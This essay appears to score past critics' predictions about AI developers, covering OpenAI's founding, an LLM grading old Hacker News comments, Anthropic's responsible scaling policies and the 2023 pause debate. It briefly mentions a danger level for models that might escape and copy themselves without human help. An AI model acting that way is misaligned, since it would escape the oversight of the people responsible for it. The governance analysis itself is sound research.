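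| Machine learning isn't general, so AGI is too remote to worry about | Commenter on Hoffman's post, 2017 | Wrong | | One model now does many kinds of task |
| OpenAI's real gain from the grant is an endorsement | Hoffman, April 2017 | Unresolved | | Little evidence of motives |
| OpenAI can't keep up with Google without far more resources | Musk, December 2018 | Moot | | It got the resources |
| The new company will be beholden to profit | Critics in Irpan, by June 2020 | Right | Unresolved | The cap has gone, but the non-profit still appoints the board |
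| The danger of GPT-2 is overblown | Academics in Nolan, 2019 | Right | Wrong | No disaster followed, but caution may have been sensible |
| Withholding GPT-2 is a publicity stunt | Critics in Nolan, 2019 | Unresolved | | Little evidence of motives |
| GPT-2's importance outweighs its risks | Open letter in Nolan, 2019 | Unresolved | | Nobody has measured what the delay cost |

By the main verdicts, three claims were right and three were wrong, a hit rate of 50 per cent. If every disputed verdict is decided in the critics' favour, four were right and one was wrong, or 80 per cent. If every one is decided against them, none was right and four were wrong, or 0 per cent. Leaving out the commenter who thought AGI was too remote would widen the range to 0–100 per cent.

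Two honest people could therefore look at the same 14 claims and reach opposite opinions of OpenAI's critics. Collecting more claims would reduce the effect of luck, but the range of possible results could be just as wide if half of the verdicts were still disputed. The disagreements are mostly about what would have happened otherwise and whether critics were judging the danger or the decision.

Hoffman alone made four of the claims. Three have been resolved, and by the main verdicts he was right about one of them. That is a poor score for someone Ngo credits as an early critic, but it is low partly because Hoffman wrote down both halves of his argument.

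The fourteen claims are also a tiny part of what people said. Alexander's post drew 798 responses, and one person is unlikely to read and score them all.

### A language model grades Hacker News

A language model can read that much cheaply. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used one to grade old discussions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. He describes the project in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025).

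His program downloaded the 30 articles on the front page for each day of December 2015, along with all their comments, which made 930 threads. It sent each thread to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking and asked the model to summarise the discussion, find out what had happened since, and pick the most prescient and most wrong comments. The model also graded individual commenters, with A+ and F as examples, and scored the thread from 0 to 10 for how interesting it was in retrospect. Karpathy spent about three hours building the program with another model. Running it took about an hour and cost about $58, or six cents a thread. (The project's front page, Karpathy's *HN Time Capsule* (2025), rounds this up to $60.)

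OpenAI's launch was on the front page on 11 December, in a thread with 1,107 points and 376 comments. In Karpathy's results for that day, it was the only one of 30 articles to score 10 out of 10 for interest. A discussion of an article about Musk's plan to stop computers from taking over scored 9.

Karpathy had told the model to give high scores to discussions that were prominent or notable in retrospect, and OpenAI had become famous, so this score doesn't measure whether the commenters were right. Anyone who used the scores to decide which threads to study would be choosing decisions by their outcome.

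Grading whole threads is still much better than searching for famous critics. Users put the articles on the front page in 2015, before anyone knew which ones would matter. The program also picked up comments that nobody had linked to for ten years, and it had to list the worst comments as well as the best. The result is very close to a denominator, and the method costs little enough to be practical for every major decision in AI safety.

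The grades are less trustworthy. In *Hall of Fame* (Karpathy, 2025), which ranks commenters by their average, many grades went to people who predicted nothing. One commenter got a B+ for recommending the novel *Still Alice*, and another got an A for correctly explaining how a beam is deflected. Someone who only submitted an article got a C, although the model's output included a note that no prediction was visible. The person in sixth place has only three grades, compared with 41 for the person in second. Karpathy says he used a weighted score, but three good grades can easily be luck.

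Hacker News users noticed similar problems in a discussion that opens with a comment by jasonthorsness. One highly ranked user pointed to an A+ thread in which he had written a single sentence, and suspected that the model was rating threads rather than individual comments. Another, who had tried not to make predictions, was surprised to be ranked. A third worried that predictions like "the sun will rise tomorrow" would score best, but a fourth looked at a couple of threads and found that the top comments were usually bold. Both could be true of different threads, because the prompt doesn't specify how much credit a prediction should get for being surprising.

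A model that knows the outcome can also make the same mistakes as people. If a commenter wrote in 2015 that OpenAI would "change everything", the model can fill in the missing details from what happened later. It isn't prompted to judge whether the commenter's reason was right, and a moot objection like Alexander's has no obvious grade on a scale from A to F. It is also not ideal for an OpenAI model to grade the people who criticised OpenAI's founding.

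In a better version, one model would split the 2015 text into claims, and the collector would fix that list before anyone checked the outcomes. A model from another company would then judge each claim, with "no prediction", "moot" and "unresolved" among the possible verdicts. The first model wouldn't be blind to the outcomes, because its training data would include OpenAI's history, so two people who disagree about OpenAI should check a random sample of its claims against the comments. The collector could also repeat the judging ten times with differently worded instructions and mark as disputed any verdict that changed.

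## A worked count: objections to responsible scaling policies, 2023–2026

Much of the argument over responsible scaling policies took place in a few long threads, so one person can work through it without a language model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes a dated list of earlier versions, which makes it fairly easy to compare what the company promised with what it did.

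### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels each paired a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. At ASL-3, a model might seriously help someone make a biological weapon, so the company needed tighter security and filters to block dangerous requests. ASL-4 was roughly for models that might be able to escape and copy themselves without human help. Anthropic put off defining the safeguards for ASL-4.

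Anthropic tested its models as they became more capable. If the tests suggested that a model was reaching the next level, the company had to have that level's safeguards in place. If it didn't, it had to stop training more capable models, or hold back the new one, until the safeguards were ready. A company that prepared early enough would never have to pause.

A LessWrong post of 1 April 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reproduces the key sentence from 2023, in which Anthropic committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. (Scaling means training larger and more capable models.)

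The 2023 version also had an escape clause, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, according to Williams and Freund of the research institute GovAI. The clause in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. If a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then press the American government to regulate. Yet when Anthropic announced that version, it said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the original as a public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

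### What the supporters expected

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, never thought voluntary action would be enough. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate AI immediately. He expected RSPs to make this "easier rather than harder", partly because they would show regulators what companies were already doing.

Evan Hubinger put more weight on the pause. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would stop, he answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. He added that the security requirements could trigger a pause on their own. He also says he was always clear that the approach depended on voluntary policies turning into regulation.

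In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky lists three goals he had for RSPs: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal, though many people assumed it was and criticised RSPs as unrealistic for that reason.

These differences affect the scoring. A critic's prediction that Anthropic would never pause under its policy counts against what Hubinger told people in 2023, but Karnofsky can say that he never relied on a pause.

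### No figure for acceptable risk

Siméon Campos wrote the most detailed criticism, the post in which he expected the framework to be "negative by default". He had spent about ten months helping write technical standards for AI alongside risk experts from industries such as medical devices.

Campos compared RSPs with ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk. An organisation that follows the usual procedure first decides how much risk it will accept. Then it lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and serious each risk is, and adds safeguards until every risk is below the limit. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactors to be designed so that core damage is expected no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic had set no such figure. Without one, Campos argued, a company couldn't show why a model that passed its tests was safe, and could easily run high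 risks without noticing.

Something close to this happened. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that AI would cross a single "risk line" early enough for companies to act but late enough to persuade governments.

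A numerical threshold might not have helped, though. If a company can't learn from a well-funded trial whether a risk is high or low, it may not know whether the risk is above or below 1 in 10,000 either. Campos anticipated this reply and pointed out that nuclear engineers began estimating the chance of rare accidents in the 1970s, when they understood such accidents poorly, and got better with practice. He was right that Anthropic would be unable to say how safe its models were, but it's less certain that his method would have solved the problem.

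Campos also complained that supporters were counting on the policies to improve, although nobody had shown that such a framework could improve substantially within a few years. Anthropic has kept revising its policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy, dropping the pause pledge and turning its most demanding security standard into a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and began publishing two new kinds of document. The Risk Report, published every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff can use. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic explicitly says are not hard commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first and came to see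 it more favourably, mainly because of these documents, but they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Some of the changes resemble what Campos asked for. In 2023 he wanted companies to describe their policies as voluntary commitments, and to say separately which rules would be sufficient to manage the risks, so that governments could impose them. Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the industry. But Campos's doubt was justified if "improve" means stronger promises, as most readers in 2023 would have assumed.

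### Would the pledge hold?

In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a 2023 dialogue with a supporter of RSPs, Oliver Habryka objected that Anthropic's policy placed no real constraints on the company. He reasoned that people regarded an RSP as something a company couldn't take back, so he expected companies to avoid committing to anything real.

On the main reading, he was wrong about this. Anthropic's promise was real enough that Karnofsky spent a year trying to get rid of it. Karnofsky also credits the old policy with work that the company would otherwise have neglected. For example, filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he thinks the RSP secured it. Habryka doubts that the filters achieve much, but they took considerable effort. Someone could still argue that a promise the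 company later withdrew was never a real commitment.

Habryka also doubted that the security requirements would make Anthropic stop, and this doubt led him and Hubinger to set up their prediction market. He looks right about this, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it became hard to keep.

Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, pointed out in May 2025 that Anthropic had narrowed its security standard about a week before announcing that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. The standard no longer covered theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights". A defender could say that the pledge was never tested, because the company had its ASL-3 safeguards ready in time, but the narrowing weakens that defence. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt wasn't so sure, because outsiders didn't know how many employees had that access. Karnofsky says people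 inside the company had understood the standard differently, and that stopping sophisticated insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available.

Someone who replied to Greenblatt had assumed that if a policy ever got in the way of a release, the company would either revise it quickly or adjust the tests. The major revision came nine months later, but it was not quick.

Habryka's other main complaint was that the policy didn't yet specify safeguards for ASL-4. He called them an IOU, since the policy left its most important decisions for later. The supporter gave a 60 per cent chance that Anthropic would spell out tests and fairly specific safeguards for ASL-4 within two years, provided that no model had reached ASL-3 by then. Habryka roughly agreed, but said the other 40 per cent worried him, because by then the policy would have won Anthropic the support of many people in AI safety.

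Anthropic activated ASL-3 in less than two years, so the forecast lapsed. The IOU also went unfulfilled, according to Williams and Freund, who say that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards and no longer mentions them. But the opposite verdict is defensible, because Hubinger answered the critic who made the same complaint by saying that Anthropic had named two thresholds. Scoring this as a success is also a little generous to Habryka, since he thought it more likely than not that Anthropic would deliver.

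He also feared that companies would learn to pass whatever tests they were given without making their models safe. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, but he believes the company's decisions were reasonable. Outsiders can't check whether they were, so the objection is unresolved.

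One of Habryka's fears was that if critics didn't object in 2023, they wouldn't be in a position to do so later, because too many careers in AI safety would depend on good relations with the companies. In 2026 many people objected, and the policy's lead author answered them at length. That counts against his prediction, although getting an answer from Anthropic isn't the same as having influence over it.

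Events also bear out Habryka's recollected warning about security against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to reach that level of security within about two years without pausing development or doing something equally drastic. He cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says its highest security level "is currently not possible".

Karnofsky recalls having similar doubts. He thought that if powerful AI arrived very soon, companies couldn't achieve security against states, but they could at least agree that it was desirable and "figure something out" later. So at least one supporter seems to have shared the objection and promoted the policy anyway. The closest dated text is by Campos, who wrote in 2023 that there was a significant chance Russia or China would steal a model protected only by ASL-3 safeguards, and that he knew of nobody involved with RSPs who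 denied it. His claim is narrower, because Anthropic hadn't designed ASL-3 to stop states.

Finally, Campos thought the escape clause nullified the commitments. Anthropic never used it. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company had to invoke the clause, but feared other developers would conclude that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it was inconvenient. The objection is therefore moot, although Anthropic rewrote the policy because competitors didn't hold back, which is the situation the clause was meant for.

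### Did safety researchers mislead the public?

Campos accused the people promoting RSPs of "selling a rosy and misleading picture". Others objected to the name. In a post that Habryka quoted in the 2023 dialogue, James Payor complained that "responsible scaling" implies that a company can scale responsibly and has no reason to just stop. He thought these assumptions were deliberate, meant to make it harder to coordinate a halt. The supporter agreed that the name was probably a mistake but didn't think it mattered much.

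By March 2025 a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* was making the milder charge that Anthropic and its employees often talked as if the company would pause until its safety measures were good enough, which might leave people with a "poor sense of what will happen". The commenter thought such a pause was unlikely, but had the impression that many of the employees believed what they were saying and hadn't thought it through.

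People wrongly thought that Anthropic had bound itself to pause on its own. Karnofsky concedes that this was an easy mistake to make, and says that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens.

Hubinger maintains that he didn't mislead anyone. In 2023 he was answering a complaint that the policy was unclear, and he still thinks its text drew clear lines. He didn't say Anthropic would never move them.

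Habryka answered with a comparison to a website's privacy policy. A user asks whether the site will share private messages, and the owner says the policy clearly commits the site never to do so. A week later the owner rewrites the policy and sends the messages to strangers. When the user protests, the owner says the earlier answer only described the policy at the time. The comparison is good because people who ask about a promise nearly always want to know what will happen. But the site's owner controls the policy, whereas an employee may sincerely repeat a promise and later see the company change it.

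Critics who said the policies would seem more binding than they were have been proved right, but Payor's suspicion that somebody intended to mislead is unresolved. Habryka argues that employees benefited because fewer people criticised them for working at Anthropic, but they would have benefited whether or not they were sincere.

### Did the policies displace regulation?

Some critics feared that governments would see less need to pass laws if companies had their own policies. This objection is the hardest to score. Christiano seems to have been answering it when he wrote that RSPs would make regulation easier.

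The objections can now be judged against actual laws. According to Williams and Freund, company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, which has a code of practice detailing its requirements. California's law also requires regular reports on catastrophic risk. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, according to the legal news service Mondaq.

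On one reading, these laws prove the critics wrong. Anthropic published its policy, other companies followed, and legislators then wrote similar requirements into law, much as Christiano had hoped. Karnofsky has found that politicians care enormously about whether a safety measure is practical. He says it is much easier to make companies do what they already do than something nobody has tried. Without RSPs, legislators might have had nothing to copy and passed nothing.

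On the other reading, the laws are weak because legislators had RSPs to copy. They mostly require companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but the companies write the frameworks. Karnofsky himself says that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. (One commenter replied that the EU code does come close, since companies agree to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. But that still leaves the decision with the company.)

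The timing of RSPs also supports the critics' case. In a footnote, Karnofsky says that RSPs appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation were roughly at their peak. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent scientists had begun to warn publicly about catastrophic risks, Britain was about to host an AI summit, and the White House was preparing an executive order. If governments might have imposed strict limits then but settled for company promises, RSPs did serious harm.

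Habryka added that most of the AI safety field's talent and funding went into tests and conditional commitments, and later put the share at around 60 per cent. Someone from METR replied that only two or three of its current staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining.

Nobody knows what legislators would have done without RSPs. Karnofsky says he has seen roughly no appetite for direct limits on training, while Habryka thinks governments were more open to direct regulation than to conditional rules. But if the policies displaced regulation, some legislators or officials should have argued in 2023 or 2024 that a stricter bill was unnecessary because companies already had policies. The claim is unresolved until somebody searches speeches, letters and committee records for such arguments. Several clear cases would favour the critics, and a thorough search that found none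 would count against them.

### Were the policies too strict?

Nearly all these critics wanted more from Anthropic. Objections that the policy was too strict are much harder to find, presumably because people who thought so had little reason to post about it on LessWrong.

The clearest early statement comes from METR, which was promoting the policies. In its first post about RSPs, which Karnofsky quotes, it warned that careful developers might slow down while careless ones moved ahead as fast as they could. METR proposed escape clauses for this case. A company that used one would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. The commenter who doubted in 2025 that Anthropic would pause also thought employees expected more caution than was "prudent given other actors".

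No company seems to have fallen behind because of its RSP, and Anthropic abandoned the pledge before that could happen to it, so METR's warning is moot. The warning could also count as self-defeating, because Anthropic gave the same danger as its main reason for abandoning the pledge.

Some people wanted companies to prove that a model was safe by examining how it works inside. The supporter in the 2023 dialogue thought that good proofs of this kind were quite unlikely within five years, so requiring them would come close to a ban. The five-year forecast can't be settled until 2028.

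Karnofsky says the old policy was distorting Anthropic's safety work. Staff preparing for ASL-4, he says, could either gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. He also worries that focusing on protecting model weights drew effort from dull but useful general security improvements. He compares the old goals to trying to beat the world record in a five-kilometre run, when aiming for a personal best would produce a faster time. His insider account may well be accurate, but he led the rewriting of the policy and is describing these problems in hindsight.

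### Fifteen claims

The table includes 13 claims with a dated record and two later recollections.

| Claim | Critic and date | Verdict | Also defensible | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a limit on acceptable risk, a company can't show that its models are safe | Campos, 2023 | Right | Unresolved | Anthropic can't show whether the risk is high or low, but a limit might not have helped |
| The policies will seem more binding than they are | Campos, 2023 | Right | | Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave this impression |
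| The escape clause will undo the commitments | Campos, 2023 | Moot | Right | Anthropic rewrote the policy without using the clause |
| The policies won't improve much within a few years | Campos, 2023 | Right | Wrong | The promises got weaker, but Anthropic now publishes more |
| The name was meant to make a halt harder | Payor, 2023 | Unresolved | | Little evidence of motives |
| Companies won't commit to anything real | Habryka, 2023 | Wrong | Right | Anthropic made a costly promise, then withdrew it |
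| The security requirements won't make Anthropic stop | Habryka, 2023 | Right | Unresolved | Anthropic dropped the pledge, perhaps before any real test |
| Anthropic may never spell out ASL-4 | Habryka, 2023 | Right | Wrong | It named thresholds but never clearly defined the safeguards |
| Companies will pass the tests without being safe | Habryka, 2023 | Unresolved | Right | Karnofsky felt pressure but defends the decisions |
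| Critics who wait won't be able to object later | Habryka, 2023 | Wrong | Unresolved | Many objected in 2026, with uncertain influence |
| The policies will make regulation harder | Critics whom Christiano answered, 2023 | Unresolved | Right or wrong | Laws followed, but they might have been stricter |
| Careful companies will fall behind careless ones | METR, 2023 | Moot | Self-defeating | Anthropic dropped the pledge first |
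| Requiring proof from a model's inner workings would be close to a ban | Supporter in the dialogue, 2023 | Unresolved | | The five years end in 2028 |
| Anthropic can't achieve security against states and will change the requirement | Habryka, recalled in 2026 | Right | | It became a recommendation for the industry |
| Rigid requirements distort safety work | Karnofsky, recalled in 2026 | Right | Unresolved | Plausible, but he is the only witness |

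By the main verdicts, five of the dated claims were right and two were wrong, a hit rate of 71 per cent. The rate rises to 100 per cent (nine right, none wrong) if every disputed verdict goes in the critics' favour, and falls to 17 per cent (one right, five wrong) if every one goes against them.

Both recollections are successes, as expected, and adding them raises the main figure to seven out of nine, or 78 per cent. The range becomes 29 to 100 per cent.

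All 13 dated claims go back to 2023, so an earlier closing date wouldn't change the result. But three of the five successes, those about improvement, stopping and ASL-4, rest largely on the February 2026 revision. Counting those three as one would give three right and two wrong, or 60 per cent.

The sample is also lopsided, because none of the dated objections that the policies were too strict has been resolved. The 71 per cent therefore covers only critics who wanted Anthropic to do more. These are also the critics people kept quoting after the pledge ended.

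### One event, opposite lessons

Habryka and Karnofsky disagree less than they appear to. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" in a comment that *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes. He thought Anthropic was right to abandon the policy but should be held to account for breaking promises. Karnofsky wishes the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally.

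Habryka and Karnofsky drew opposite lessons from its failure. Habryka said that "if-then commitments are dead" and urged people working on them to press for rules that take effect immediately. Karnofsky thought the failure mainly showed that there was little political will to slow AI down. He reasoned that if governments wouldn't support a pause that applied only once AI became dangerous, they were even less likely to support one now.

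Others responded to the revision in different ways. Hubinger said that people should now put less faith in RSPs as originally conceived, because the regulation they depended on had become extremely unlikely. The researcher davidad thought that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as small steps towards an international agreement, but concluded that racing was now the right move because no such agreement was in prospect. Sam Bowman of Anthropic endorsed davidad's point about voluntary slowdowns and admitted that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop.

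The critics can all claim the same event because it fits all their theories. Suppose one theory is that companies never keep costly promises, and another is that no company can afford to slow down without government support. If both give an 80 per cent chance that Anthropic would drop its pledge, the fact that it did is no reason to prefer one over the other.

Evidence on which Habryka and Karnofsky differ would help more. Habryka's advice would look better if a legislature directly limited training while conditional rules kept failing, and Karnofsky's would look better if such limits kept failing while governments gradually made companies' conditional promises enforceable. The laws passed so far fit Karnofsky's view slightly better, since they build on company frameworks and none caps training. But they contain hardly any of the conditional pauses that RSPs were supposed to lead to, which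 is Habryka's point.

The supporter who told Habryka that his view of RSPs had "aged better than mine" made a limited concession. The supporter was comparing the opinions each had given in a linked post, probably the 2023 dialogue. If so, this was the person who had given Anthropic a 60 per cent chance of spelling out ASL-4. The supporter planned to write more about "how I was wrong and why", but disagreed with significant parts of Habryka's 2026 comment, which called for abandoning conditional commitments. Citing the concession as support for abandoning them therefore overstates what the supporter conceded.

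By the main verdicts, two of Habryka's four resolved claims from 2023 were right and two were wrong, so the concession also doesn't mean that he was right about most things. His view could still have aged better than the supporter's, because the supporter was more hopeful about the question that mattered most, whether Anthropic would follow through.

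## Judging critics who objected to every available option

Campos and Habryka opposed Anthropic's policy, but both wanted people to do something else. Other critics seem to oppose whatever AI companies and governments decide, so whenever a decision goes badly they can say that they warned against it. If enough decisions go badly, they will have a respectable hit rate. A reader deciding whether to rely on them needs to know whether they object more often to decisions that turn out badly than to those that turn out well.

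### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often a critic objects to decisions that turn out badly, divided by how often the critic objects to decisions that turn out well. Take 20 decisions, ten of which turn out badly. Critic A objects to eight of the bad ones and two of the good ones, so A's ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. Critic B objects to all 20, for a ratio of 1 ÷ 1, or 1.

To use the ratio on a new decision, a reader first estimates the odds of a bad outcome without the critic's opinion, and then multiplies:

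odds after the objection = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the odds start out even, an objection from A raises them to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, while an objection from B leaves them even. But B has ten vindicated objections and A has only eight, so B will look better in a retrospective that lists the warnings that came true.

Unlike B, who always objects, A also provides evidence by staying silent. A didn't object to two of the bad decisions and eight of the good ones, a ratio of 0.25, so if A knows about a decision and doesn't object, the chance of a bad outcome falls from 50 to 20 per cent.

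A's hit rate is 80 per cent, but only because half of these decisions went badly. Suppose that in future only one decision in five goes badly. The odds of a bad outcome then start at 1 to 4, and A's objection raises them to 1 to 1. A will be right half the time, with the same skill and the same ratio of 4.

It also explains the result for the invented critic who objected to 40 out of 100 decisions. That critic's ratio fell from about 1.3 to about 0.2 when more of the unopposed decisions went badly, although the hit rate didn't change.

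With so few decisions, any ratio is rough. A critic who objected to eight of the ten bad decisions and none of the good ones would have an infinite ratio, implying that the next decision they objected to was certain to turn out badly, and nobody should be that sure. A simple correction is to add one imaginary objection and one imaginary silence to each group, which gives 9/12 ÷ 1/12, a ratio of 9.

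B may still know something. Perhaps B called seven of the bad decisions and two of the good ones disastrous, and the other eleven merely unwise. B's use of "disastrous" would then have a ratio of 3.5, nearly as high as A's. Or B may have had a good idea each time of what to do instead.

### Four options in 2023

A universal objector is a critic who opposed every member of the option set, which is all the courses of action open to the decision-makers at the time, including doing nothing. B opposed all 20 decisions that people took, but that doesn't make B a universal objector. To identify one, the collector lists the option set, marks which options each critic opposed, with a dated record for each mark, and asks which option the critic ranked first.

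In 2023 there were roughly four options for advanced AI. Developers could carry on without limits or make conditional commitments such as RSPs, governments could pass binding regulation, or everybody could pause at once. These options overlap, since someone can support a pause until regulation is ready. They also became available at different times. Anthropic published the first RSP in September, so nobody could have opposed it in March.

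The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, brought the pause into the argument. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by every key developer. If the companies didn't agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Meanwhile, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and policymakers would work on new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

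No pause followed. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute and organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he hadn't expected it to stop the companies. In a press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the institute pointed to other developments since March, including hearings in the US Congress and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. It's hard to say how many would have happened without the letter.

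### Too weak, a distraction, a gift to rivals

Within days, people attacked the letter for several different reasons. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, said he hadn't signed because it asked for too little. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and thought countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But he wrote that the six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium".

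DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, objected that the letter distracted people from harm that AI companies were already doing, and listed the exploitation of workers, data theft, fake media and the concentration of power. Gebru and her co-authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. Most of all, they wanted regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output. They also rejected the idea that "our only choice is how fast to run".

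In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute replied to several objections. It denied that working on future harm meant neglecting present harm. Some people feared that other countries would catch up, and it answered that six months was too short for that. As a precedent, it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. It also conceded that its proposals for governments would take longer than six months.

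Yudkowsky's stronger proposal also drew objections in an EA Forum thread about his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One commenter expected it to fail and to damage the field's credibility with people who might otherwise have helped. Another worried that if nothing terrible happened for a few years, people might ignore the next alarm. A third called bombing Chinese data centres suicidal. Someone pointed out that Israel had bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war, but neither country had nuclear weapons.

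### The pause debate

In September 2023, West announced an EA Forum debate about whether to push for a pause (*Debate series*, 2023). According to Alexander's summary, *Pause For Thought* (2023), everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but the organisers couldn't find anybody to defend the plain six-month pause.

Alexander gave several reasons. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare to train their next big model anyway. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so afterwards companies might make one big jump instead of several small steps that researchers could study, which people call a compute overhang. And the companies that cared most about safety would be the most likely to obey, so they would lose ground to the others.

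Some people preferred to save a pause until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have more advanced models to learn from. If the West was then two years ahead of China, it could stop for almost two years and still be first. But people might not recognise the moment when it came, or know how big the lead was.

David Manheim proposed a pause until governments had set up a regulator for the most powerful models, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. Thomas Larsen had a version of the same plan. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop and, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), also agreed with Manheim that large training runs had to pause under a multilateral agreement. Holly Elmore wanted activists to take the case for a pause to the public, in a post of 20 September in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate* (2023).

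Nora Belrose (2023) opposed any pause in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She argued that alignment research is almost inseparable from work that makes models more capable, and that it had gone badly when researchers had no advanced models to work with. She also predicted that illegal laboratories would appear, that the least careful researchers would move to countries without a pause, and that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.

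Matthew Barnett feared that a temporary pause would become permanent, as some temporary bans have, but was willing to consider a licensing system. Quintin Pope cared most about preventing AI from concentrating power. He would support rules that helped small laboratories catch up and oppose rules that favoured a few big ones.

The table adds Tegmark's own view, from TIME's *Max Tegmark*, and four people from the argument over RSPs. A dash means these texts contain no clear view on that option. A wider search would fill in some of the dashes.

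| Author | No limits | Conditional commitments | Binding regulation | Immediate pause | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Against | – | For, as a worldwide ban | Better than nothing | Indefinite worldwide stop |
| Tegmark | Against | – | For | For | Approval before launch |
| Gebru and colleagues | Against | – | For | Against the letter | Transparency and accountability rules |
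| Manheim, Larsen | Against | – | For | For | Pause until a regulator is ready |
| Bensinger | Against | – | For, by treaty | For | Total stop |
| Elmore | Against | – | – | For | Pause won by public pressure |
| Barnett | – | – | Open to licensing | Against most forms | – |
| Pope | – | – | Depends on who gains power | – | Limits on concentrated power |
| Belrose | Closest to her view | – | – | Against | Current pace |
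| Hubinger | Against | For | For | Unrealistic for now | Commitments that become law |
| Christiano | Against | For | For | More feasible later | Regulation |
| Karnofsky | Against | For | For | For, if global | Global pause |
| Campos | Against | Against | For | – | Established risk management |

Nobody in the table opposed all four options, so it would be unfair to call any of them a universal objector. Even Yudkowsky, who has a reputation for opposing everything, ranked a six-month pause above no pause. However, several rows are based on Alexander's summary. People who write a whole post about policy are also likely to favour one option, and universal objectors are probably more common in comment threads.

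The table also doesn't show some disagreement about what a pause is. After the debate, Manheim was surprised by how misleading the terms were, and thought many opponents were arguing against something that supporters of a pause hadn't proposed. A collector who records only "against a pause" may later score someone on a plan they never discussed.

### Three kinds of critic who look alike

Some critics favour an option that the decision-makers won't consider. Suppose the directors of an AI company ask outsiders whether to release a model in March, June or September, and a critic replies that they shouldn't build it at all. If the list contains only the three dates, this critic has opposed every option. But the directors could also have cancelled the model, which they left off the list because they disliked the idea. Decision-makers could make any opponent seem to object to everything by leaving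 out the option that opponent prefers. The list should therefore include everything they had the power to do, however unwelcome.

One such critic, an opinion writer in Scientific American, thought that the efforts of governments and AI companies wouldn't be enough, and wanted AI development to stop until people had talked properly about safety. Any company could have stopped its own work. Yudkowsky's worldwide stop is harder to classify as an available option, because no single company or government could have brought it about, although a government could have proposed a treaty. One commenter on Hubinger's 2023 defence of RSPs argued that what counts as realistic partly depends on what people ask for, and that calling a moratorium unrealistic makes it less likely. If the commenter is right, anyone collecting objections shouldn't be quick to drop an option just because insiders dismissed it.

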